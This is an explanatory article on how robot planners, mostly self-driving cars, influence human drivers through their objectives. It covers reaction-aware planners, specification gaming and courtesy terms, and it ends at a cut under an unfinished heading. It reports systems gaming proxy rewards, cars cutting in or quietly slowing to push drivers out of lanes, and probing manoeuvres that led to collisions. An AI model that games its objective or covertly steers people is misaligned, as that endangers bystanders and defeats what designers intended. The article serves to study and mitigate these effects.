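# Unintended influence on people in robot planning: how specified objectives produce it and how to prevent it

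## How robots plan around people, and what counts as unintended influence

Unintended influence in robot planning is a change in a person's behaviour that a robot causes because the change raises the robot's score, but that its designers did not ask for in that form. It is studied in human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that deals with machines working near or with people. Most of the research concerns self-driving cars, and some concerns robot arms, drones and decision aids. A robot can influence people this way without malfunctioning if it has a reasonable-looking goal and predicts their reactions well.

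A robot car might be driving in a lane that ends in two hundred metres, while a person drives at a steady speed in the next lane, a few metres behind. The robot car has to change lanes before its own lane ends, either ahead of the person or behind them.

### The objective and the plan

To choose between the two, the car's planner needs an objective, a formula that scores outcomes. Engineers call it a reward function when higher scores are better and a cost function when lower scores are better. In the driving example from *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), the reward counts how far the robot car travels and how much distance it keeps from the human's car, and weights set how much speed counts relative to safety. Write x for the current situation (both cars' positions, headings and speeds), u_R for the robot's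 steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, and u_H for what the person does in that time. The robot's total reward is then R_R(x, u_R, u_H). The formula has to include the person's actions because whether the cars collide depends on what both the person and the robot do.

The planner computes a whole sequence u_R, carries out only the first command, measures where everyone now is, and computes a new sequence. This method, called model predictive control or receding-horizon planning, makes up for many bad predictions. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) reports an online study in which 234 people solved route puzzles together with a robot avatar. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept its original plan. Even with replanning, each plan is scored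 only up to its horizon, so anything that happens to the person after that does not affect the score.

### People as moving obstacles

Older planners predicted u_H beforehand. They assumed the other car would hold its lane and speed, and kept the robot car out of the space that car was about to occupy. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as physically safe, but defensive and opaque. In the merging scene, the planner predicts that the person's car will be exactly where the robot car needs to go, so the robot car brakes and tries for the next gap, where another car is coming.

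A similar caution can stop a car altogether. The Week, quoting The New York Times, describes a Google test car in 2009 that could not get through a four-way stop, where all drivers must stop and then take turns. The car kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes the general version, the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complicated that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

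Better forecasting does not solve this. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a forecast does not depend on the robot's own plan, it assumes that nobody will react to the robot, however accurate it is otherwise. The paper also notes that the strongest planners that reasoned about other road users on nuPlan, a benchmark that tests planners in simulations based on recorded driving, still used constant-speed forecasts. The paper's own planner, which predicts reactions, beat the previous best results in September 2026, with the largest gains in the scenes where drivers interact most.

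### Putting the person's reaction inside the plan

The remedy is to let the forecast depend on the plan. A human response model, g, takes the current situation and a candidate plan and returns what the person will do. The robot then chooses u_R to maximise

R_R(x, u_R, g(x, u_R)).

Sagheb and colleagues find that existing methods for influencing people generally share this nested form and differ in what they use for g.

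An example with invented numbers shows the effect of this change. Suppose the robot car loses one point for each second of delay and 100 points for a crash. Merging behind the person delays the robot car by 4 seconds, so it scores −4. Under a constant-speed forecast, merging ahead ends in a crash and scores −100, so the planner chooses to merge behind. If the forecast is replaced with a g that predicts the person will brake, merging ahead scores 0, and the robot car cuts in. This makes the person brake and lose 3 seconds, although nobody instructed the robot car to make them brake, and the score doesn't count their delay.

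Calculus gives the same result for rewards that vary smoothly. A small change in the plan alters the reward by two routes:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂g/∂u_R)

The term ∂R_R/∂u_R is what the robot gains directly from its own movement. The product is what it gains through the person, calculated as how much the person's action affects the reward times how much the plan changes that action. Treating people as moving obstacles sets ∂g/∂u_R to zero, which makes the product zero. When g responds to the robot's plan, the product can be nonzero, and the optimiser uses it just as it uses the steering. Dragan calls the result an underactuated system, meaning that the controller moves some parts of the system, including the person, only indirectly.

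Influence requires only that the robot's reward depend on what the person does and that the person be willing to adjust to the robot. Both conditions hold on almost any road that robots and people share.

### What goes into the response model

In a best-response model, the person treats the robot's plan as fixed and maximises their own reward function, R_H. In a hidden-strategy model, the person follows a strategy the robot cannot observe directly, such as driving aggressively or cautiously, and the robot's behaviour can change that strategy. In a trust-dependent model, the person's reaction depends on how much they trust the robot, and the robot's behaviour raises or lowers that trust.

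In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the robot continually estimates whether the person is leading or following and picks motions that may change that role. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a robot car weighs asserting its right of way against keeping the driver's trust.

A best-response model needs R_H, which usually comes from inverse reinforcement learning. This method uses records of a person's behaviour to estimate the objective they seem to follow. It assumes that people are roughly rational, so that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward: P(u_H) ∝ exp(R_H). It then looks for the reward weights that make the recorded behaviour likely. If the recorded drivers leave long gaps even when they are in a hurry, the estimated reward function gives long gaps a high value. The standard version,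 as Dragan notes, learns from people acting in isolation, whereas drivers in a merge respond to each other.

A Nash equilibrium describes the case where the robot and the person each anticipate the other. It is a pair of plans in which neither side gains by changing its own plan alone. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling people this way: solving the full game takes too much computation; when the two reward functions differ, there are many equilibria and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind; and people do not make everyday decisions like that. Leader-follower (Stackelberg) planning avoids solving the full game by having the robot move first and the person respond as well as they can, but it assumes that the person never tries to influence the robot in return.

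Real traffic only partly supports the leader-follower assumption. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured when drivers changed speed in six sets of recorded traffic. In 44 to 59 per cent of merges, depending on the dataset, the two vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other, which looks more like simultaneous choice. In 34 to 48 per cent, one vehicle clearly moved first and the order mostly held to the end, as a leader-follower model would predict. But moving first did not guarantee a reaction. In about 41 per cent of the pairings that could be assessed, the other vehicle made a new change afterwards; in the rest, it had already begun to adjust before the supposed leader acted.

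Li and colleagues stress that timing does not show how drivers decide. Still, a planner whose g always treats the person as the follower is probably wrong about a large share of merges, and its likely error is expecting people to yield more than they will.

### Specification gaming

The robot car that cut in did well by its formula, but it may not have done what its designers wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles hitting the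 same targets and never finished the race.

In each case the designers specified a proxy reward, which only approximates what they wanted. "Lose no time and hit nothing" is a proxy for driving well among other people, but it omits most of what makes a driver tolerable. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this gap matters more as optimisers improve, because stronger ones find loopholes that weaker ones miss. The gap also matters more as g, the robot's model of how people respond, improves. A car that predicts other drivers will hold a constant speed cannot exploit their willingness to brake, but a car that predicts their braking can.

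They also describe a hypothetical case in which a system could exploit a loophole in its objective by influencing people. A traffic system is meant to satisfy its users' preferences. It can earn a high reward either by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

### Influence, and the ways it can be unintended

Sagheb and colleagues define influence by comparing a new robot policy with an initial one, where a policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed. The new policy is influential if it earns a higher expected total reward than the initial policy and the person responds to it with a different policy from the one they followed at the outset. A pedestrian who slows down to stare at a delivery robot has changed their behaviour, but this doesn't count as influence because the robot gains nothing from it.

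Taken strictly, the two parts of the definition can both be met when the robot's reward rises for one reason and the person changes for another. The paper's informal wording rules this out, because it requires the change in the person to be what helps the robot. Under either version, a change can count as influence whether or not it is good for the person or intended by a designer. Sagheb and colleagues do call influence "intentional change", but the intention here amounts to the robot's optimisation.

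So "unintended" can mean several things. The simplest is an effect nobody asked for. The designers of the merging car wanted it to reach the other lane safely and soon. They were not trying to make another driver brake hard, but they did not rule it out.

Sometimes designers do ask for an effect on the person but don't expect the way the robot achieves it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), a car backed up slightly at a junction to get a human driver to go first. The optimisation produced this behaviour without anyone coding it. Unexpected solutions need not be bad. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They acknowledge that there is no objective way to draw the line between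 the two kinds.

Influence can also change how a person behaves later. In an example from Sagheb and colleagues, drivers may become more aggressive after robot cars repeatedly merge in front of them. A planner with a horizon of a few seconds and a fixed g cannot predict this change. The change may even lower the robot's reward, in which case it is a consequence of influence but does not meet the two-part definition of influence itself. It could still be the most important of the three for the people on the road.

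### Where influence becomes manipulation

Influencing people is not wrong in itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that some would be useless if they did not. For example, a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster has to change what the students believe. The paper uses incentives, intent, covertness and harm to distinguish manipulation from other influence.

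A planner built on the nested formula has an incentive to influence the person, because its actions affect its reward through the person. More surprisingly, it also has intent as Carroll and colleagues define it. They count a system as having intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. The planner fits this description quite literally, because it evaluates g for every candidate manoeuvre. The machine can therefore intend, in this limited sense, an influence that its designer did not.

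Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of an attempt to change them. On this account, a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The driver in the merging scene sees the robot car coming over and can either brake or crash. This is closer to coercion, which Carroll and colleagues, following earlier work, explain as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. A robot that hides what it can do so that a person does more of the work is much closer to manipulation.

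Some papers put less weight on secrecy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that guilt trips can manipulate people openly, and treats covertness as a useful but sometimes unreliable proxy for manipulation. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or the designer's objectives. They say this can happen without anyone planning it. They accept influence that helps users towards their own goals, if it is open and users who understand it can refuse it.

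That test suits a care robot and its patient better than it suits traffic. A robot car's user is its passenger, but the car also influences the driver in the next lane, who never chose to deal with it and can refuse only by driving on at some risk. If anything, influencing that driver needs more justification than influencing a user.

Harm is the hardest of the four to define, because it requires a baseline for how the person would have fared otherwise. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing this baseline involves value judgements. They also mention that a system can be bluntly kept from acting on the incentive by making it optimise with a deliberately wrong model, in which its outputs do not affect the person. The moving-obstacle forecast is such a model, and it produced cars that could not merge. Designers who want a car that can merge have to keep a responsive g and change something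 else, usually the objective.

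## A self-driving car that steers other drivers

Much of the later work on influence in driving builds on one planner with a responsive g, which Sadigh and colleagues presented in 2016. Their 2018 journal version combined it with a method for learning about individual drivers. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the mathematics and the experiments step by step.

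### A driver made of five features

The planner uses a best-response model, so it needs the driver's reward function, R_H. Sadigh builds this function from five features, each of which is a number that depends on the cars' positions, headings and speeds. They measure how close the driver is to the edge of the road, how close to the middle of a lane, how far from the speed limit, how well the car points along the road, and how close it is to the robot car. The reward for a single moment is a weighted sum of the features,

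r_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅,

and R_H adds this up over the planning horizon. The speed feature, for example, is (v − v_max)², where v is the driver's speed and v_max is the speed limit. A negative weight on it penalises driving much slower or faster than the limit. The feature for closeness to the robot car is a bell-shaped hill centred on that car and stretched along the direction it is heading. A driver therefore loses more by being five metres behind the robot car than by being five metres to its side.

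The weights come from applying inverse reinforcement learning to Sadigh's recordings of one person in a driving simulator. The robot cars in the simulator followed fixed routes, so the model driver reflects how one person drives among cars that don't react.

### Differentiating through the driver

With R_H in hand, the planner can predict the driver's reaction to any plan u_R:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

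This assumes the driver knows what the robot car will do over the whole horizon. Sadigh starts with a more realistic driver, who guesses the robot car's next moves from what it has done so far, but then replaces the guess with the car's actual plan, reasoning that the horizon is short enough for a person to guess well. As a result, the model driver can begin to brake for a cut-in that has not started yet.

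To improve a plan, the optimiser needs to know how much the driver's best reaction shifts when the plan shifts a little. This is the slope that a moving-obstacle planner sets to zero. No formula gives u_H* directly, because finding it is an optimisation problem in its own right. But at the driver's best action, a small change in that action gains the driver nothing, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This has to stay true when the robot car changes its plan and the driver adjusts. Differentiating the condition with respect to u_R gives

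(∂²R_H/∂u_H²) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0,

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver chooses a speed u_H and prefers 30 metres per second, while the robot car pushes u_R metres into the driver's lane. Let R_H = −(u_H − 30)² − 4u_R·u_H, so that speed reduces the driver's reward more the further the robot car intrudes. The second derivative with respect to u_H is −2 and the mixed derivative is −4, so the slope of the driver's best speed with respect to u_R is −2, meaning that each metre of intrusion slows the driver by 2 metres per second. If the driver cares a quarter as much about the robot car, the 4 becomes a 1 and the slope becomes −0.5.

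The planner therefore has the most influence over drivers who most want to avoid a crash. A small intrusion can greatly change how a careful driver behaves, but the planner has little effect on a driver who is looking at a phone.

A standard optimiser uses this slope to adjust the plan until no small change improves the score.

### Cutting in to save time

In one experiment, Sadigh simply tasked the car with reaching a destination as quickly as possible. In a lane-change example on a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merged behind the person when the planner treated them as a moving obstacle, but merged ahead and relied on them to brake when it used the best-response model. Sadigh and colleagues report in the journal version that planning with the response model was more efficient than treating the person as an obstacle.

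This is the clearest case of unintended influence in their work, because the task does not mention the other driver's speed. The car makes the driver slow down only to open the space it needs. The merge did not surprise the researchers, who were looking for plans that use other drivers' reactions, and they describe the results as more efficient and communicative driving. But a company that gave its cars the same task would get the same merge even if it didn't want it. The task also doesn't reward a gentler merge that takes slightly longer.

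### Rewarding an effect on the driver

In three other scenarios, the researchers deliberately rewarded the car for influencing the driver. They started with R_control, a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions, and added R_affect, which scored what the driver did.

In a highway scenario, R_affect was minus the square of the driver's speed, so the robot car scored higher when the driver went slower. The two cars started in separate lanes, and the robot car moved in front of the driver because the model predicted that the driver would brake.

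Another scenario began with the robot car ahead of the driver in the same lane. R_affect depended on the driver's sideways position. One version rewarded moving the driver left, and another rewarded moving them right. The robot car occupied two lanes, which left the third as the driver's best choice. This works on the model driver because the bell-shaped penalty is high behind the robot car and lower in the free lane.

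Dragan explains that at a four-way stop, the car's reward was higher if the person went through first. The car backed up slightly, which made it safer for the person to go, so in the planner's model the driver's best response was to go first. Human drivers probably read the same movement as an invitation, so the manoeuvre may work on them partly as a signal, a concept the planner does not have.

In these three scenarios, only the car's methods were unforeseen, and they affect the driver very differently. Backing up gives the driver more room, while cutting in and blocking lanes take room away. R_affect does not favour considerate methods, so the car uses one only when it happens to score well.

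### The study with human drivers

Sadigh tested these three scenarios on 10 people, eight men and two women, all with at least two years of driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. For each scenario, Sadigh compared how people drove when the self-driving car used R_control alone with how they drove when it also used R_affect.

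With R_control alone, people on the highway kept speeding up. With the added term, the robot car cut in and people braked, so their squared speed was significantly lower (p < 0.0001). In the lane-blocking scenario, people drove further left when the reward favoured the left (p < 0.0001) and further right when it favoured the right (p < 0.001). At the four-way stop, significantly more people went first when the car's reward favoured that (p < 0.0001). People reacted in the predicted direction, but not exactly as the model driver did.

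A planner that had learned from one driver could therefore get ten others to move in a chosen direction, at least in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. The study provides less evidence about the cut-in that saves the car time, because the researchers demonstrated it on a simulated driver. In the dissertation, the study's conditions differ in the reward, although Dragan's summary gives the impression that the study compared the response model with a planner that treats people as obstacles. The results therefore show what happens when designers reward a car for influencing people, but not how much a car influences them when it is only trying to save time.

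### Probing: acting to find out what a driver is like

Sadigh acknowledges that drivers vary, and that some are so aggressive that they would not brake when a car merges in front of them. The extension lets the planner estimate what kind of driver it is dealing with. It keeps a belief b(θ), which is the probability that the driver is of type θ. When the driver does something, the planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

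b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

A passive version of this waits to see what the driver does. Sadigh's version also rewards the car for making the driver do something informative:

reward = λ · (H(b) − H(b_new)) + r_R

Here r_R is the car's ordinary reward at each moment, H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the belief is, and λ sets how much weight the car's objective gives to information. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

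For example, suppose the planner assigns equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted, so the entropy of its belief is 1 bit. If the robot car stays in its lane, both types of driver carry on as before and the probabilities don't change. Suppose that when the car edges towards the driver's lane, attentive drivers brake 90 per cent of the time and distracted drivers 20 per cent. Seeing the driver brake then raises the probability of "attentive" to 82 per cent, and seeing no braking lowers it to 11 per cent. On average, the entropy falls to about 0.6 bits. If λ is large enough, the car will swerve slightly towards the driver to gain those 0.4 bits of information.

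In simulation, the car nudged into the other lane on a highway, braked in front of the person's car, and inched into a junction. The researchers had not programmed any of these moves. They simulated the distracted driver by lowering the learned driver model's weight on avoiding collisions.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the same three situations, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. Averaged across the probing and passive versions, the planner's estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing made the estimate significantly more accurate for both groups. The car also adjusted to its estimate, returning to its own lane when the driver was distracted and stopping or even backing up at the junction.

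Probing can help the person too. In another simulation, the planner had to infer whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into the car's lane. The car slowed down and moved over slightly, because a driver who wanted to merge would then start to do so. This let the driver merge sooner, although the car's reward had no term for helping other drivers.

The information term is a proxy for understanding the driver, and it scores a frightened reaction as highly as a calm one if both are equally informative. The ordinary reward was supposed to keep the probing safe, but Sadigh reports that during the experiments the car sometimes came dangerously close to the person's car, and there were collisions.

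### From driving style to hidden goals

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) use probing to decide whom to influence. Their robot car drives in front of a person on a two-lane highway and tries to find out how fast the person wants to go. A passive observer gets this wrong, because a driver stuck behind a car going 20 metres per second looks like someone who wants to drive at that speed.

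In their simulation, the driver wanted to go at 25 metres per second. After 50 seconds, the most likely value for that speed was estimated at 23.56 with probing and 19.86 without it. The researchers suggest a cut-off of 23. For drivers above it, the robot car approaches a gap in the inner lane and brakes to block them, and they move over. Wang and colleagues describe this as helping the driver merge, because they think many people stay in their lane out of habit even when they would do better to change. The driver may well arrive sooner, but the robot car is also using its better estimate of what the driver wants to influence what they do.

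Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply a similar idea away from the road. Their robot has a list of goals that a person might have and, for each goal, a set of ways in which the person might pursue it. In every situation it measures how much these predictions disagree:

M = Σ D(π_i, π_j), summed over all pairs of goals

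Here π_i is the probability of each next action if the person has goal i, and D measures how different two such predictions are. Ghose and colleagues call a situation with a high M a critical decision point. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both mix batter, so watching them mix it reveals little about which they are making. Once the batter is ready, one reaches for a frying pan and the other for a muffin tin. The robot looks several steps ahead and picks actions that bring the person to such a point early, while still making progress on the task.

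The researchers tested this in a kitchen task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, using both simulations and real robots. Their method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they tested, including maximising information as Sadigh and colleagues do. Ghose and colleagues argue that this older approach makes a robot take many wrong actions when several goals share the same first steps. In hide-and-seek, their robot also caught the hider sooner than one that searched at random or simply moved closer whenever it saw the hider.

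The same planning method lets a robot work out what a cook is making, which usually helps the cook, and work out a hider's goal, which makes the hider lose the game. It needs a complete list of possible goals and assumes the person's goal won't change, so it could misread someone who changes their mind halfway through a recipe.

### Moving drivers to make room on the road

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses the planner of Sadigh and colleagues for a public purpose. Robot cars can leave more space for other traffic by following each other closely in a group called a platoon. They can do this only when no human driver is between them, so Lazar and colleagues have the robot cars rearrange the traffic.

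Suppose that a fraction α of the cars in a lane are robot cars. Each car has length L and normally keeps a gap h to the car in front, but a robot car behind another robot car keeps a smaller gap, h̄. If the cars are in random order, the chance that a given car and the one in front are both robot cars is α². The average space per car is then

L + α²h̄ + (1 − α²)h.

If all the robot cars are together, every one of them except the leader can use the smaller gap, and the average in a long line of cars is

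L + αh̄ + (1 − α)h.

If cars are 4 metres long, the gaps are 30 and 11 metres, and half the cars in a lane are robot cars, the average space per car falls from 29.25 to 24.5 metres, so about 19 per cent more cars fit on the road. Lazar and colleagues calculate that the gain for these lengths can reach about 20 per cent. They add that 20 per cent more capacity would halve congestion delay under a common formula for traffic delay.

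The robot cars first move to the lanes that a central plan assigns them. They can merge into small gaps because they predict that the drivers behind will slow down. If a lane is for robot cars only, each robot car in it checks whether a person is driving behind it and, if so, gets that person to leave. It can do this by slowing down until the person loses patience and changes lanes. Finally, the robot cars in any remaining mixed lane form platoons, which can mean leading more drivers away.

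Lazar and colleagues write that optimising the robot car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what the human driver does. They use the phrase while explaining the mathematics, where it seems to mean little more than causing a change, but it fits the lane-clearing manoeuvre rather well. A driver behind a slow car has no way of knowing that it is going slowly to get rid of them, whereas a driver who sees a car cutting in knows what they are reacting to. By Carroll and colleagues' test of covertness, the lane-clearing manoeuvre is therefore closer to manipulation than the merge is.

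The designers did intend these drivers to change lanes, and they built the method into the plan. But their objective leaves out how the change affects each driver. It measures capacity, the number of cars that fit on the road, so moving someone out of the lane they preferred counts purely as a gain.

The evidence comes from simulations of 20 cars on a two-lane road, with simulated drivers instead of people. Road capacity was mostly between the level without influence and the theoretical maximum. To keep the computation manageable, each robot car predicted the reactions of only one driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed. So a car that brakes to get the driver behind it to move does not predict how the next driver back will react. Lazar and colleagues warn that differences between real people could change the results considerably.

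### If the driver does not brake

A plan that depends on a driver's reaction can end in a crash if the driver reacts differently. The driver may be distracted or stubborn, or may have got used to robot cars and stopped giving way. In the recorded merges that Li and colleagues studied, moving first often failed to produce a new reaction from the other vehicle, which suggests that the risk is real.

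Sadigh's dissertation describes a method for finding such failures. It searches for driver behaviour that would cause a collision, while keeping the driver's reward function within a set distance of the learned one. Sadigh sets this distance by measuring how much individual people differ from the model. The search found such behaviour in a driving example, so the plan can fail with someone who differs from the model only as much as ordinary people do.

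Replanning offers some protection, because the car can give up a manoeuvre when the driver does not respond. How much it helps depends on how soon the planner detects the lack of response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot car merges 10 metres ahead of a driver who is going 5 metres per second faster and does not brake. If the robot car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it loses another 6.25 metres of the gap before it matches the driver's speed. If the planner reacts after half a second, the gap is 7.5 metres and the cars do not touch. If it takes a full second, the gap is 5 metres and they collide. Every manoeuvre that depends on a driver's reaction has a moment after which the car can no longer back out safely.

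*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2019) splits the planning problem into two games. The strategic game covers a long horizon with a simplified model of how the cars move, and in it the car and the driver can influence each other. The tactical game covers the next few seconds in detail and uses the strategic game's results to evaluate where each manoeuvre leads. The method also allows for drivers who do not always choose their best action. It addresses the 2016 planner's short horizon and its assumption that the driver only reacts to the car. However, it does not make the driver's interests part of the car's reward, so a planner with a longer horizon may also find more ways to influence people.

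*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a robot that may influence a person only while it still has a backup action that would keep the person safe. In a simulated task where a robot arm and a person reach for objects on the same table, the robot was less cautious than one that prepared for the worst a person could do, but it still kept a high safety rate. In the merge, this rule would let the car edge into the lane and continue only while it could still get out of the way. The rule protects people only when they react in ways the planner considers possible, and motorway traffic moves much faster than the robot arm and person in the test.

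Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that influencing other drivers can itself improve safety, and describes the planner's actions as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. This is plausible at a junction where two cars are each waiting for the other. But safety constraints only determine whether the car may rely on a driver to brake. They give the car the most freedom to do so with drivers who always brake, and those drivers lose the most time to cars that cut in. To protect them, the car's objective has to include a courtesy term, which penalizes the inconvenience the car causes.

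## Adding a courtesy term to the car's objective

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed the courtesy term for cars whose selfish cost functions led them to cut people off and inch into junctions to go first. They think such behaviour is sometimes good driving, but would not want to see it all the time. They conclude that as planners get better at predicting people and optimising, designers have to rely more on the cost function to capture what they want.

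### A price on other people's inconvenience

Their robot car minimises

C_R = C_self + λ_c · C_court.

C_self covers the usual concerns of safety, speed, comfort and progress towards the goal. C_court is the courtesy term, and the weight λ_c, which can be any number from zero upwards, sets how much it counts. The courtesy term is

C_court = max(0, C_H − C_base).

C_H is the person's cost under the robot car's plan. The baseline, C_base, is the cost the person would have had in some imagined alternative. Because of the max, the term penalizes the car for making the person worse off than the baseline but does not reward it for making them better off. The rest of the method is the leader-follower planner of Sadigh and colleagues.

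In the merging example with invented numbers, cutting in did not delay the robot car but delayed the driver by 3 seconds, while merging behind delayed the robot car by 4 seconds. If the baseline is an undisturbed drive, the courtesy term adds a penalty of 3λ_c for cutting in. At λ_c = 1, the robot car still cuts in because the penalty of 3 is less than the 4 for merging behind. It merges behind only if λ_c is above 4/3.

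So the courtesy term puts a price on inconvenient influence without ruling it out. Calculus shows why the incentive survives. When the person is worse off than the baseline, a small change in the plan alters their cost by

dC_H/du_R = ∂C_H/∂u_R + (∂C_H/∂u_H) · (∂g/∂u_R).

At the person's best response, ∂C_H/∂u_H is zero, so only ∂C_H/∂u_R remains. The car still gains as much as before from making the driver brake, but the courtesy term adds a penalty for the harm that the manoeuvre itself does to the driver's situation.

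### Inconvenience compared with what?

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines. With the robot-absent baseline, the person's cost is the lowest they could achieve if the robot car were not on the road:

C_base = min over u_H of C_H(x, u_H).

They call this very generous, since the robot car is in fact there. With the helpful-robot baseline, the robot car does whatever is best for the person, such as braking to let them in:

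C_base = min over u_H and u_R of C_H(x, u_R, u_H).

This may also ask too much, because the robot car sometimes has a passenger whose time matters. With the carry-on baseline, the robot car keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago, and the person makes the best of it:

C_base = min over u_H of C_H(x, u_prev, u_H),

where u_prev repeats the robot car's previous command over the whole horizon.

The choice of baseline can decide who goes first. Suppose a person wants to turn right at a junction while the robot car approaches from their left, driving straight on. Say the robot car's own cost is 1 and the person's is 7 if the robot car goes first, and 4 and 2 if it yields. Without the robot car, or with a fully helpful one, the person could turn at once, so the baseline is 2. If the robot car carries on, the person has to wait, so the baseline is 7.

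| Plan | Car's own cost | Person's cost | Car's total, baseline 2 | Car's total, baseline 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 1 | 7 | 1 + 5λ_c | 1 |
| Yield | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With a baseline of 2, the car yields when 1 + 5λ_c is more than 4, that is, when λ_c is more than 0.6. With a baseline of 7, going first causes no inconvenience by definition, so the car never yields, however large λ_c is.

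Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated this junction. The robot car slowed and let the person turn with the robot-absent and helpful-robot baselines, but went first with the carry-on baseline. They explain that the courtesy term was already zero in that case, so braking would only have raised the car's own cost.

Their reason for giving no credit for help comes from prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge outcomes. It holds that people compare an outcome with a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Sun and colleagues treat the baseline as the reference point and infer that a courteous car should give more weight to avoiding inconvenience than to providing extra convenience. But the max gives gains no weight at all, which goes further than prospect theory does. If gains counted half as much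 as losses, yielding in the example with a baseline of 7 would total 4 − 2.5λ_c, and the car would yield once λ_c exceeded 1.2.

The max is also the only reason the baseline affects the plan. Sun and colleagues considered simply adding the person's cost to the car's own, but decided against it because the car would then be penalized for costs it had not caused, which might make it too cautious. However, C_base is the same for every plan the car compares, so subtracting it cannot change which plan comes out best unless the max replaces a negative difference with zero. With the helpful-robot baseline that never happens, because no plan can leave the person better off than the best possible one. A car with that baseline therefore drives exactly like one that adds λ_c times the person's whole cost to its own, which is close to what planners based on social value orientation do. The same is true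 of the robot-absent baseline in a scene with two cars, as long as the robot car's presence can only add to the person's cost. In such a scene, only the carry-on baseline produces a kind of courtesy that simply weighting the person's cost would not.

None of the baselines includes right of way. The carry-on baseline happens to match ordinary traffic rules at the junction, where a driver turning onto the road often has to wait for the traffic already on it. It works badly for the lane-clearing manoeuvre of Lazar and colleagues, because once the robot car has slowed down in front of a driver, staying slow counts as no inconvenience. The same is true when a car has begun to cut in and carries on with the same command. With the robot-absent baseline, the whole delay would count in both cases.

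### Merging, turning left and passing an obstacle

The other simulations used a road at one-tenth scale, and the robot car planned one second ahead. In a lane change, the robot car and the person both started at 0.85 metres per second, or about 31 kilometres per hour at full size. All three baselines are the same here, because in each the person would have driven on undisturbed. With λ_c at zero, the robot car merged into a small gap and the person braked. With a moderate λ_c, it left a larger gap and the person did not have to brake hard, and with the highest λ_c, the gap was large enough for the person to keep their speed. When both cars started slightly faster, at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous car slowed down and merged behind.

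The left turn had a similar result. The selfish car turned across the path of an oncoming person, who had to brake. The courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the person had passed.

In the last scenario, an obstacle blocks the robot car's side of a two-way road, so the car has to pass it in the oncoming lane, where a person is approaching. Sun and colleagues used the helpful-robot baseline. The selfish car pulled out and forced the person to brake, while the courteous car waited.

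They then added a third car behind the robot car, which also had to get past the obstacle and reacted to what the robot car did. If λ_c was high enough, the robot car backed up to block the third car until the person had gone by, then passed the obstacle.

The courtesy term created a new unintended influence, the blocking of the third car. The robot car did better on its objective because the third car changed its behaviour, and the objective did not include the inconvenience to the third car. The robot car backed up to take room away, whereas the car in Sadigh and colleagues' four-way-stop experiment backed up to give someone room. Sun and colleagues call the behaviour "truly collaborative", though they doubt that it would be practical on real roads. They had also named blocking another road user as something a fully helpful car might do. They assumed that the third car was not a person,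 but on a public road it would probably have people in it, and reversing towards them could be more dangerous than the braking it was meant to prevent.

### Whether human drivers are courteous

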